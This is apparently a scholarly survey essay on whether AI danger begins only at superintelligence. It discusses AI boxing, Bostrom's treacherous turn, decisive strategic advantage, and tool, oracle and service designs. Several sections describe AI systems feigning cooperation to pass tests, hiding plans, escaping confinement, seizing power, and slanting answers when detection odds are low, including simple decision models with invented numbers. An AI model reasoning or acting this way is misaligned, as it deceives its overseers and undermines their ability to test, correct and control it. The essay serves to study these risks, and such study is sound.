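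An oracle can't meet that condition, because it exists to communicate. Chalmers's more hopeful remarks therefore apply to systems that people only watch, and they give little reassurance about systems that people question. In another part of the paper, he suggested building an AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own, and he thought it might pose fewer risks than an autonomous one if a responsible person controlled it. He gave two reasons for not pursuing the idea. Such systems might not be feasible, since the best route to intelligence might be through general intelligence. They would also be only a temporary solution, because sooner or later somebody would build machines with capacities like ours, perhaps by copying the workings of a brain into a computer. He then set such limited systems aside and assumed for the rest of the discussion that AIs have goals.

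Chalmers limited his discussion to systems with goals. His reasons concern whether goalless systems are possible and how long people would be content with them, not how harmful they would be in the meantime. His clearest statement about danger concerns powerful systems above the human level. He expected disaster if one of them had the wrong values, and he thought that indifference to human existence would be bad enough. This implies that, for systems with goals, danger starts no later than a little above the level of the cleverest human.

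### A superintelligence by definition, and a prisoner of unknown ability

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) set out to formalise confinement and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from a technological singularity while "allowing humanity to benefit from the superintelligence". Unlike Chalmers, he was still trying to hold the superintelligence, at least for a while. His later essay *The AI containment problem* still framed the question as one of keeping a superintelligent agent in sealed hardware. He expected superintelligent programs in the near future and thought that long-term confinement was unlikely to work. Planning for the strongest prisoner makes sense for someone designing a secure box, but we can learn very little from such a design about what a weaker system could do without one.

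Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) also use human-level ability as a lower limit in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous machines. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system with broad abilities instead of one specialised skill. Their introduction includes the human level in the definition, saying that AGIs "would perform at or above the human level" across many domains, including new ones. Ordinary "narrow" AI reaches that level only in particular fields such as chess or arithmetic. This definition works well for choosing the subject of a survey, but it leaves out systems between the two categories, such as a program that can discuss almost anything slightly less well than a competent adult. That program is too broad to be narrow AI and too weak to be AGI.

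*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, handles this question best. It considers a research team that has built a new system and wants to test it before using it. The team doesn't yet know how intelligent the system is or what it will try to do, so the container has to be ready before anyone finds out. The paper warns that the tests themselves could be risky if the system turns out to be at human level or above. It also argues that there must be some level of intelligence past which talking to a system is unsafe, but doesn't say what that level is.

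Suppose a laboratory builds a larger model every six months and the fifth is the first that can manipulate its testers. If the team decides on precautions only after testing each model, it will test the fifth under the precautions chosen for the fourth. This problem arises at whatever level of capability danger begins, so the argument for a container doesn't depend on danger beginning at superintelligence. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy thought light measures were enough for the AI research of their day. That was sensible for the weak systems of 2016, such as game-playing and image-recognition programs, but a laboratory can't assume the same of its next model without knowing what that model can do.

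### Why superintelligence was the standard case

Most of the writers who gave a reason argued that machines wouldn't stay at the human level for long. The idea is older than Good's intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Vinge had little doubt that more intelligent machines would follow shortly after human-equivalent ones, and wondered what the world would look like a month or two, "or a day or two", after the runaway began. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described human-level AI as leading "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that their institute's aim was to prevent a catastrophe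 from an intelligence explosion.

One of Chalmers's illustrations shows how little time this could leave. Suppose that a machine slightly above human level takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The successor needs two years of its own time as well, which is one year of ours, and so on. After $n$ generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of $1.1^n$ and the time that has passed, in years, is

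$$T_n = 2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + 2^{\,2-n} = 4 - 2^{\,2-n}.$$

After eight generations, the machines are a little more than twice as intelligent as the first one, and six days of the four years remain. The other 41 generations needed for a hundredfold increase fit into those six days. Chalmers pointed out that physical limits would stop the process before it became infinite, and he expected much slower progress himself. He allowed decades for the step from human level to above-human level and decades more for the step to superintelligence, though he thought years would be a reasonable guess for each. Still, if the illustrated schedule is roughly right, a box that works only for machines up to twice human ability will fail within days of the first machine that exceeds that level, so only a box designed for a superintelligence would be worth building.

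The schedule depends on every generation improving by the same 10 per cent. Chalmers considered the possibility that the gains would shrink, with an improvement of 10 per cent leading to one of 5, then 2.5 and so on. The product $1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \cdots$ levels off at about 1.21, so the machines would stall roughly a fifth above where they began. People would then live with slightly superhuman machines indefinitely, and a box that could hold those would be well worth building. He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he didn't find them very likely.

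Confinement could also lengthen the time a system spends at intermediate levels of capability. A machine in a virtual world can run only as fast as the computer that hosts the world, and Chalmers regarded this as an advantage because people could examine early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion. But if the box works in this way, the prisoner will remain short of superintelligence for a long time, so better confinement weakens the reason for ignoring moderately capable prisoners.

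Yudkowsky's box page doesn't link its prisoner's level of intelligence to an intelligence explosion. It assumes a transhuman AI because his opponents proposed to lock one up. That is fair in a dispute with them, and he argued for the explosion elsewhere. Yampolskiy's 2011 paper refers to the singularity Chalmers described, so it adopts Chalmers's reasons along with his problem. The 2015 survey sets the level in its definition of AGI, before any argument about speed. Drexler later questioned whether self-improvement had to happen inside a single agent.

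Even if the explosion argument is sound, it explains only part of the pattern. It gives a reason for not dwelling on machines between the human level and superintelligence, since they wouldn't be around for long, but not for passing over machines below the human level, which come before the explosion and could last for decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half. On those figures, people would spend at least a generation with improving machines that were still less able than themselves. Vinge expected the wait to end between 2005 and 2030, and described the machines before then as eliminating drudgery and then jobs.

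Good's 1959 threshold makes even the dividing line uncertain. A machine worse than people at most tasks but better at designing machines could start the intelligence explosion on its own. Development might then go from a system that seems too weak to worry about to a superintelligence without a recognisable human-level stage, and a laboratory that waited for an all-round human equivalent before building its box would have waited too long.

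## Why does the treacherous turn tie danger to decisive strategic advantage?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a laboratory that can't tell when it needs a box could act too late if it tightens its precautions only after a machine does something alarming. An AI with harmful aims has a reason to behave well for as long as people can stop it, so the alarming behaviour may start only when they can't. His argument therefore ties open hostility to the AI's power compared with everyone who might resist it, and intelligence matters mainly as a way to get that power.

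### How a good record becomes misleading

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, starts with a story about ordinary automation. Over some years, AI comes to run trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, a drone fires on civilians, and investigators trace the accidents to bad judgement by the software. Some people call for regulation and others for smarter software. The smarter software has fewer accidents, so the public concludes that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

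Next, researchers build a general AI that can improve itself, and they test it in a confined environment that Bostrom calls a sandbox. The AI cooperates, and does so more with each improvement. Anyone who still objects is in a weak position, because earlier alarmists were wrong about robots and the system has passed its tests. Large industries and many careers also depend on the technology. The researchers release the AI, and the story ends in catastrophe.

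Bostrom explains that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The accident figures in the story are accurate, but they measure only harm done by mistake, such as when a truck misjudges a gap, and better software makes fewer mistakes. An AI whose aims conflict with ours does harm when it succeeds, and a more intelligent AI succeeds more often.

Bostrom relies here on three claims he defends elsewhere in the book. He thinks that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a brilliant machine needn't care about people. He also thinks that very different goals would give a machine similar reasons to acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with people, who use resources and are made of them. And he thinks that the first superintelligence could get so far ahead of everyone else that it could shape the future alone. He uses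 the treacherous turn to argue that testing such a machine before release wouldn't reliably show that it was safe, because both a friendly AI and an unfriendly one would have reason to behave well in the sandbox in order to be released.

A weak AI may also cooperate without pretending anything, and *Treacherous Turn* mentions trade as a reason. An agent that can't take what it wants by force does best by trading with others on terms that benefit both sides, as a small country trades with a large one it couldn't invade. This cooperation depends on the balance of power.

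The AI's motive doesn't have to be survival either. In one of Bostrom's variations, an AI expects that if its programmers terminate it, they will build another with a similar goal. It might then malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something and trust the next design more than they should. The harm comes from the successor, and the original AI never turns on anyone.

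Bostrom predicts that weak systems will behave well, but he doesn't predict that their aims will be harmless. In the version where the AI deliberately plans the turn, it has the same values before and after, so the latent danger is there from the start. Whether this describes today's language models is a separate dispute, since some readers think the models simply do what people ask.

He also describes how the turn could happen without an earlier plan. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in the ways the sponsor had in mind, such as answering questions helpfully, having a delightful personality and earning money, and it gets better at these as its ability grows. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would meet the goal more fully and reliably. It goes ahead if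 nobody can stop it by then; otherwise, it may hide the idea until it is stronger.

Until that moment, this AI had nothing to hide. Someone who read all its thoughts the week before would have found only a wish to please the sponsor and sensible ideas about how to do it. The flaw was in the goal, which covered cases nobody had considered, and only a perceptive reader would have seen it.

### An advantage over whom?

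Bostrom's AI no longer needs to hide once it has a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have won its owner the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom's threshold therefore depends on the AI's opponents as well as its own abilities. An AI that could take over a world of badly defended computer networks might have no chance ten years later, after everyone had repaired them. It could also cross the threshold without improving, if the people who might have resisted it became careless.

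According to Grace, Bostrom thought the advantage would depend on the gap between the leading project and its rivals, and that faster progress would widen this gap. Leading projects in the past were usually a few months to a few years ahead. A project with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if ability doubles every year, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week.

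Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting view to the notes, thought such a gap unlikely. New technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Its budget would then be equivalent to ten trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of the world's output. A member of the reading group answered that a project needn't outproduce the world if it can outfight the main armies, or steal faster than others can produce. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to producing than to fighting, so a very rich firm would be more likely to lose its assets to a government than to seize anyone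 else's.

Grace adds that strategic advantage belongs to whoever can act as a unit. All the copies of an AI together could be far more capable than humanity and still have no such advantage, because they might work for thousands of different owners.

The group also argued about history. Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men, which looks like a decisive advantage on a smaller scale, but much of their success was due to disease and local allies. An AI could have human allies too, if it advised one side in a war. Someone suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first few atomic bombs. Someone else recalled that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it. If people still can't agree decades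 later on whether the American advantage was decisive, an AI might find it hard to know beforehand whether its own was, and would have to act on a probability.

### When would an AI strike?

A simple model makes the choice explicit. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and isn't taken from Bostrom. Let $W$ be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, judged by its own goals, $L$ the value of a failed attempt, and $C$ the value of continuing to cooperate. If its chance of success is $p$, it does better to strike when

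$$pW + (1-p)L > C,$$

which is the same as

$$p > p^* = \frac{C-L}{W-L}.$$

Suppose a successful attack is worth $W=100$ to an AI and a failed one is worth $L=0$. If cooperation is worth 60 to the AI, it attacks once its chance of success exceeds 0.6. If cooperation is worth only 5, the threshold drops to 0.05, so the AI will attack even when it is almost certain to lose. Two AIs with these thresholds could be equally intelligent and equally hostile, and differ only in how much they would lose if an attack failed.

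How often a laboratory replaces its AI would affect $C$. Suppose the AI gains 6 for every year it stays in service, and each year the owners replace it with probability $s$. Its expected total is then $6/s$. If they replace one system in ten each year, $C$ is 60 as before, but if they replace half, $C$ falls to 12 and the threshold to 0.12. Frequent replacement gives an AI less time to grow strong, but also less reason to wait. An AI that expects a successor to carry on its goals doesn't lose everything when an attempt fails, so its failure value $L$ is higher. With $L=30$ and $C=60$, its threshold drops from 0.6 to about 0.43.

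So far, nothing in the model requires a decisive advantage, or anything close to one. The requirement arises because the AI can wait. If an AI has a 0.7 chance of success now and can safely expect a 0.95 chance next year, striking now is worth 70, which beaats cooperating forever at 60, but waiting a year and then striking is worth 95. It keeps waiting as long as its chances improve by enough to make up for the delay. Bostrom's typical AI delays its treacherous turn until success is close to certain because it is patient, is growing stronger, and has no rival that might get there first.

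If one of these conditions fails, the turn may come much earlier. Suppose a rival AI has an even chance of taking over within the year, which would leave our AI with nothing. Waiting is now worth only half of 95, or 47.5, and cooperation has lost half its value too. The AI should strike at once even if its chance of success is as low as 0.5. Sotala (2018) argues without numbers, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, that if several AI projects exist, each system has a reason to act when its chances are best, however slim, because they may only get worse.

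The size of the prize affects the calculation differently. Bostrom thought a superintelligence more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to take control of the world. One member of the reading group suggested a reason. A government offered even odds of world domination or destruction would probably decline, while an AI that wasn't averse to risk and wanted the resources of distant galaxies might accept. In the model, $W$ could be a million for such an AI. With $C=60$, its threshold would be 0.00006, so any real chance of winning would be better than permanent cooperation. But the AI would also gain enormously from each small improvement in its odds, so it would be very patient unless something hurried it.

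Shulman compared the same three outcomes four years before Bostrom's book, in a reply to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend, for example, to improve themselves, unless their designers took explicit steps to prevent it. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman 2010) argued that these tendencies are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly, but not confidently, defeat humanity. Such an AI would be less likely to succeed if it tried, and it would also have less motive to try. In the model, an AI with $C=60$ and a 0.3 chance of success doesn't try, so the risk of a takeover is zero rather than 30 per cent.

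His proposals amount to raising $p^*$. He suggested that if nobody can build a reliably safe AI, people might build systems whose demands are easy to satisfy. An AI that wanted only a fixed supply of computing power could get nearly everything it wanted by cooperating. With $C=95$, it wouldn't strike until its chance of success exceeded 0.95. People could also commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force. This is harder, because the AI has to believe the promise, and people who offer generous terms to a dangerous AI may want to withdraw them once it no longer seems dangerous. The AI's own promises are no more reliable if it expects to be much stronger next year.

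The inequality covers only an all-out attack. An AI could also do something small and dishonest. Take one with $C=60$ that can slant a single answer in a way that is worth 1 to it, and suppose that it loses everything if its owners find out. With a chance of detection $d$, slanting the answer pays when

$$(1-d)(60+1) > 60,$$

that is, when $d$ is below 1/61, or about 1.6 per cent. The AI needs no strategic advantage for this. It needs only an answer that its readers can't easily check.

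If the owners punish a slanted answer mildly, the AI can take more risk. If it would lose only 4 times what a slanted answer gains, instead of 60 times, slanting is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below one in five. A careful AI may also slant more than one answer. Suppose the chance of detection is 1 per cent each time, and an AI that is caught loses 60 times the gain from one answer plus all its earlier gains. It should slant 39 answers and then stop, because by then it has too much to lose. About a third of such systems would be caught before they stopped. The company would see a few minor scandals and a larger number of clean records, some of them belonging to systems that had cheated 39 times.

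### Can tests tell us anything?

The philosopher John Danaher accepted that an AI able to plan could behave in the way Bostrom describes, but thought this created a serious problem. If hostile systems behave well, no amount of good behaviour can rule out hostility. Somebody might even have already built a system that threatens us all and is hiding the threat. Danaher expected Bostrom, who usually reasons in probabilities, to say that a large amount of reassuring evidence should count heavily against a treacherous turn, but he found no such qualification in the chapter.

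As with the decoys in the 2012 oracle paper, what matters is how much likelier a safe system is to pass than a hostile one. Suppose a safe system passes a test 99 times in 100. If hostile systems hide well and pass 95 times in 100, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.95} \approx 1.04.$$

If weak hostile systems usually blunder and pass only 30 times in 100, it is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.3} = 3.3.$$

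Someone who at first thought a system equally likely to be hostile or safe would become 51 per cent confident in its safety in the first case, and 77 per cent confident in the second. Danaher's worry therefore applies to skilled hiders but not to clumsy ones.

More tests help less than one might expect because they aren't independent. A system that knows how to hide in the first test will probably hide in the tenth. If the tests were independent, passing ten would multiply the odds of safety by about 1.5 if hostile systems hide well, and by about 150,000 if they blunder. But if half of all hostile systems can hide perfectly, passing any number of tests can at most double the odds of safety, which would raise a 50 per cent probability to no more than 67 per cent.

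A failed test is informative even if hostile systems hide well. In the first case, hostile systems fail 5 times in 100 and safe systems fail once, so a failure multiplies the odds that a system is hostile by five. A laboratory that expects skilled deception should therefore take a failure very seriously and find very little reassurance in a pass. People under pressure to release a product are likely to do the opposite. Bostrom's reassuring malfunction complicates this, because an AI that fails on purpose may choose a failure that misleads its examiners.

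Another answer to Danaher is to use evidence that doesn't come from behaviour. Engineers might prove something about a system's design, or inspect its internal workings for signs of a plan. Bostrom was not optimistic about inspection, since a clever AI would expect it and disguise its thoughts. But disguising a thought while still using it sounds hard, particularly for a system that has only just become clever enough to see that it should. An AI might also show good faith by doing something that a hostile one wouldn't. Similarly, a shopkeeper who intends to stay for twenty years can buy expensive fittings that wouldn't repay a swindler who plans to leave in a month. Such a signal is difficult to design for an AI, because a hostile one with the whole future at stake would do almost anything to look friendly.

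Testers could also try to make the turn happen early, under safe conditions, as the decoys were meant to do. A bolder suggestion, from discussion of Bostrom's book, is to give the AI an overriding goal that it can achieve only by getting past its restraints, such as finding a secret code that lets it print a victory message and shut down. An AI clever enough to escape would then reveal this by stopping. In terms of the strike inequality, the designers offer a very large prize at fairly good odds. But the AI might arrange to restart itself to win again, and it might do a lot of damage on the way to the code.

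### The sordid stumble

The likelihood ratios leave open whether weak hostile systems blunder. Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build general AI, expects them to. He calls his alternative to Bostrom's treacherous turn the "sordid stumble", in which a young AI with undesirable values clumsily reveals them before it can deceive anyone.

In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a review of Bostrom's book and related work, Goertzel (2015) grants that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to expect one. He thinks Bostrom shows that many terrible outcomes are possible, then writes as if they were likely. Even if nearly any goal can in principle go with nearly any intelligence, he argues, this tells us little about the machines people will actually build, because engineers will build, teach and live with them rather than draw minds at random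 from all the possible ones. He proposes experiments with AIs below human level to find out when such systems turn on their makers and whether their relationship with their makers affects this.

He expects clumsiness because the system would have limited resources. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he considers a system that grows from below human level to human level while people teach it human values, consistently and in real situations. He assumes it has little computing power beyond what its teachers' requests demand. He argues that such a system will very likely end up with the values it was taught, because having them is a much simpler problem than faking them. Human values are complicated, and anyone who tells one lie soon needs others to support it. For a similar reason, people who live for a long time in a foreign culture often end up sincerely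 adopting its customs. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* gives a semi-formal version of the same thesis.

The argument is plausible for a system that must work out every polite answer by asking what a decent person would say and then overriding its own preference. But an AI that wants paperclips might need only one extra thought, "do what they ask until you are strong", and could otherwise use the same knowledge of human values as a sincere system. Goertzel allows that his thesis may hold for some designs more than others. The condition about spare computing power is also demanding, because a company that sells a system for difficult work will want it to have plenty of capacity, and most of its users' questions will be easy.

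Goertzel took his idea from Richard Loosemore, who has a sharper objection. Loosemore considers an AI that understands what its makers mean by "make people happy" but decides to wire up their brains anyway. He asks why it didn't behave like that all along, for example by writing a sonnet when told to put a red block on a green one. He argues that a machine that ignores what it knows about the meaning of its instructions would have failed the simplest tests years before.

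Early testing works well against an AI that misreads instructions, but not against one that reads them correctly and has a different goal. Bostrom's sponsor-pleaser puts the red block on the green one because this pleases the sponsor, not out of obedience. It passes every early test and makes no clumsy mistakes to notice. During that stage it is as likely to pass as a safe system, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the tests can't distinguish the two.

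For systems that do have something to hide, Bostrom and Goertzel disagree largely about how much time passes between when an AI first has a reason to deceive and when it can deceive well. Small children show that there can be a gap, since most three-year-olds lie badly, though one occasionally gets away with it. If the gap lasts two years and the laboratory tests every month, it has about 24 chances to catch a bad liar. If one model has no reason to deceive and the next can already deceive well, the laboratory has no such chance. Bostrom's expectations of rapid progress and of a turn without warning therefore support each other, while Goertzel's stumble requires slower growth, or at least testing at many intermediate stages. Goertzel expected the step from human-level machines to a transformed world to take well under sixteen years, which leaves the laboratory some time but not much.

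### Catastrophe without domination

Sotala, who wrote about the risks of general AI for the Foundational Research Institute, also asked whether an AI needs a decisive advantage to do terrible harm, and concluded that it doesn't. He defines a *major strategic advantage* as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", and counts a risk as catastrophic if it might do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An AI that attacked too early, killed hundreds of millions and was then destroyed would have had a major advantage but never a decisive one.

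If $m$ is the ability at which an AI has a major strategic advantage in a given world, and $d$ the ability at which it has a decisive one, then

$$c^* \le m \le d.$$

The gap between $m$ and $d$ may be wide. The EA Forum's entry notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because someone who dominates the world may also have to be safe from every later attack. For example, an attacker could destroy a city's water supply by succeeding once, but would have to succeed every day to rule the city afterwards.

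Sotala also separates danger from general superintelligence. To be dangerous, an AI needs only what he calls crucial capabilities, the skills that allow it to do great damage, such as manipulating people, attacking computers and making biological weapons. It could be mediocre at most other things. How much skill is dangerous depends on the defences, so a given skill in designing germs is a greater threat to a world with poor vaccines. Human-level intelligence is already enough for enormous damage in the right position, since whoever controls a nuclear arsenal can start a world war.

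Sotala puts the capability at which an AI might stop cooperating anywhere from "very low to very high". In one of his scenarios, which he calls the wars of the desperate AIs, many groups build hostile prototypes of modest ability. Each prototype suspects that a stronger one exists, so it attacks while it still has some hope, and a few do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI needn't aim at conquest when it first betrays people, since it might only want enough independence to defend itself against more powerful AIs. These early failures would serve as the warnings Goertzel expects, but they would do far more damage than a laboratory blunder. They might also leave society in turmoil and less able to coordinate against the next system.

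Sotala (2019) concludes in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that an exclusive focus on decisive advantage may be unwise. Bostrom's argument is still sound for the case he described, a capable and patient AI, but we can't assume that machines are harmless below the point where that AI would strike. The strike inequality supports the same conclusion, since an AI with $C=5$ strikes with a one-in-twenty chance of success, and each of the nineteen failures in twenty may kill a great many people.

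### When the only move is an answer

An oracle's attack has an extra step, because somebody has to act on its answer. Suppose the chance that its owners carry out a harmful design unchanged is 0.3, and the chance that the design then does what the oracle intended is 0.5. The oracle's chance of success is 0.15, well below the threshold of 0.6 for an AI with $C=60$ and $L=0$. Advocates of oracles hope the extra step will have this effect.

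But an oracle's failures are also cheaper. When a robot attacks its owners and loses, its intentions are plain. When an oracle proposes a factory design with a hidden flaw and an engineer finds the flaw, it looks like a mistake, and all complicated designs contain mistakes. The owners may correct it and carry on. If failure leaves the oracle with 55 of its 60, the threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{60-55}{100-55} \approx 0.11,$$

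and a 0.15 chance is now good enough. Limiting an AI to answers lowers its chance of success, but it may lower the price of trying by more. The owners can do something about this by treating a suspicious error as a possible attack, at the cost of shutting down some honest oracles that made honest mistakes.

An oracle's owners have one advantage over a robot's owners, because everything an oracle does is in its transcript. They can keep the answers and examine them again in five years with better tools, so a slanted answer that goes undetected today may be detected later. An oracle that foresaw this would have to hide the slant from future checkers as well as present ones, which would make the 1.6 per cent limit much harder to meet. Re-examining the answers helps only if detection still matters by then and the harm is reversible.

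An oracle may also gain power without attacking. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company, but controls it in practice because its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk a job by going against it. He imagines Google following such an adviser through a series of questionable decisions, each of which makes the company more powerful, until Google is the dominant power in the world. In Bostrom's story, years of good conduct hide the danger until the AI is strong, whereas Sotala's AI becomes strong through its good conduct, because every sound piece of advice makes the next one harder to refuse. The adviser needs to be better than the managers only at business strategy.

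All these calculations assume that the oracle values what happens after its answer. The short-sighted oracle that Armstrong and others hoped for cares only about its score on the present question, so it would never behave well this year in order to strike next year. But it also wouldn't fear losing its place. In the slanted-answer example, the AI held back because it stood to lose 60, and for a short-sighted oracle that figure is zero. It will slant any answer that scores better slanted, unless the checkers are certain to notice before they score it. An owner would therefore see more bad answers, and see them earlier, than from a far-sighted oracle with the same ability.

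## Did the advocates of tools and services tie danger to capability at all?

Even a short-sighted oracle tries to raise a score. In 2012 Karnofsky proposed building tools, which would not try to raise one. An agent, in his description, calculates which action would most increase some quantity, such as a company's profit, and then carries that action out. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the best action, the intermediate outcomes it would lead to, and other actions that scored well. He thought programmers could separate the calculating from the acting in nearly all modern software, so they could turn an agent into a tool by replacing the instruction that acts with one that reports.

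He didn't regard this as an oracle, because the oracles he had read about were either hostile AIs locked in a box or AIs with a carefully designed wish to be helpful. A tool has no wishes. It might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to mislead the person who asked, since it would gain nothing by doing so.

Karnofsky placed the danger mainly in the kind of system. He thought a general AI running as a tool was far safer than an equally able one running as an agent. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent for an agent vastly more intelligent than people, even if its builders gave it what they believed were good aims and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument that it was safe. But that figure is for an agent that nobody could stop, and he gave none for a moderately able one. He also granted in passing that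 tools are dangerous, without saying how or from what level of ability.

Some people had told him that even a tool would have to act, because it would need to gather data before it could score its options. He answered that it could work from a fixed set of data and, if more would help, explain what it needed and why. Once people had seen that it handled these requests well, they could let it skip some of them. This is sensible, but it can also gradually turn a tool into an agent, because a firm that has approved ten thousand requests without finding a bad one will probably stop reading them.

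### Yudkowsky on the search inside the tool

Yudkowsky replied within a few months. Karnofsky had sketched his tool in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of Yudkowsky's institute. The program would go through all possible actions, predict and score the outcome of each, and report the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky pointed out that not even Google Maps goes through all possible routes. It needs shortcuts that find a good route while ignoring most of the others, and on harder problems the main difficulty is finding those shortcuts. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of Rubik's cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that could improve on such results would have to do original research and write its own programs, even if its last instruction were to show the plan rather than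 carry it out.

Showing the reasoning is difficult too. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible games. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm just by thinking that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers could require the program to give answers that people understand, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on the listener. One reader of the exchange imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die of it soon, and he kills himself in despair, which meets the program's target because the disease is gone at no cost.

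Karnofsky answered that programmers solve such problems all the time, and gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't think as people do but has a display anyone can read. He and Yudkowsky then argued about the algorithm that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting which films people would like. Yudkowsky thought it would be much harder to find out why this algorithm, a blend of 107 others, made a given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its designers had good displays for that purpose and had used them to improve it. He called this an intuition, and neither man had checked.

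Both sides may be right, but about different questions. A user can check a route by driving it and a film by watching it, even without understanding the calculation behind it. But he can't check a factory design by building it if the first failure would poison the town. So a tool's danger depends on how hard it is to check an answer safely before acting on it, and checking tends to get harder as the tool gets further ahead of its users. Capability does matter, then, but relative to a particular user on a particular question.

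Yudkowsky had put more weight on the level of ability four years earlier. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he wrote that powerful optimisation is frightening to be near, and he measured its power by how small a target a process can hit in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection has no mind, but selecting for reproduction produced a species that has altered much of the Earth's land. On this view it matters little whether anyone calls the process a tool.

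Google Maps illustrates a problem with the measure. A trip through 40 junctions with three exits at each has about twelve billion billion possible routes, and the program finds one of the best. An adviser that picks the most persuasive of a million speeches performs a far less powerful search by this measure, but most people would worry more about the adviser. The kind of possibilities searched seems to matter as much as their number, and speeches can change people's minds. That is closer to Karnofsky's view than to the measure. Yudkowsky's post also gives no number at which the power of a search becomes dangerous.

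Yudkowsky argued that "only answer questions" is very hard to turn into an exact goal, though he didn't claim that an oracle was impossible. Suppose the designers forbid every effect on the outside world except the answers, with an infinite penalty for breaking the rule. The computer's spinning disk pulls very slightly on objects in the next room, so the AI incurs the penalty whatever it does, and the rule no longer favours one action over another. Designers could make that mistake with an AI of any ability, but he was worried about what a superintelligence would do with it. In his reply to Karnofsky he also wanted specialists to compare the risks of systems that rewrite themselves with those of systems that don't, and of plans that pass through a person with those that don't. So he thought the kind of system mattered as well, but he objected to treating it as an obvious solution.

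### General ability without a general agent

Karnofsky described one program at a time. Seven years later, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered what would happen if people built a great many programs, including some that build other programs.

His basic unit is the service, a task that a system performs for a client. The client can be a person or another program, so translation and the speech recognition inside a translation app are both services. He thinks the language of goals better suits a machine that pursues its own projects, because it has no client. Large services use smaller ones. A self-driving car that chats with its passengers would combine vision, route planning, speech recognition and conversation, and engineers could test each of them separately.

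Drexler places general intelligence in the process of making systems, whereas people usually picture a single system that can learn to do anything. Suppose a vet wants a program that reads X-rays of horses. One service asks her what she needs, another proposes designs, and others train the candidates, try to break them, and monitor the finished program in her surgery. If the services can also meet a shipping company's very different request, and any other, they have general intelligence in his sense, because they can develop new abilities on demand. But the vet's program can only read X-rays, and none of the services that built it has to be good at everything.

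Separating learning from doing sounds odd because in people they go together. Drexler asks readers to imagine an expert who has taken a drug that blocks new long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems, and we would still call her intelligent. Software developers routinely separate learning from doing. They train a system, freeze it, and release thousands of identical copies that learn nothing while they work. They can then train a better version on the copies' collected experience and test it before anyone uses it.

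Drexler argues that an intelligence explosion wouldn't need Good's ultraintelligent machine. If AI can eventually take over any human task, it can take over the tasks that make up AI research, one after another, and each step speeds up the rest. Programs were already finding better designs for neural networks in 2017. Drexler sees no obvious limit to the pace, but the improvement would happen across a whole field, as it does now, rather than in a single system that rewrites itself. He therefore accepts the premise that led Vinge and Chalmers to worry about confining a superintelligence, but denies that rapid improvement has to produce a system that needs confining.

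### A translator that knows everything

Drexler's main example of a safe superintelligent service is a translator, which is an oracle of sorts because it takes in text and gives back text. It would translate better if it knew psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and there is no natural limit to how much knowledge would help. But each job ends when the translation is delivered, and nothing the system does for one client needs to serve a purpose that outlasts the job.

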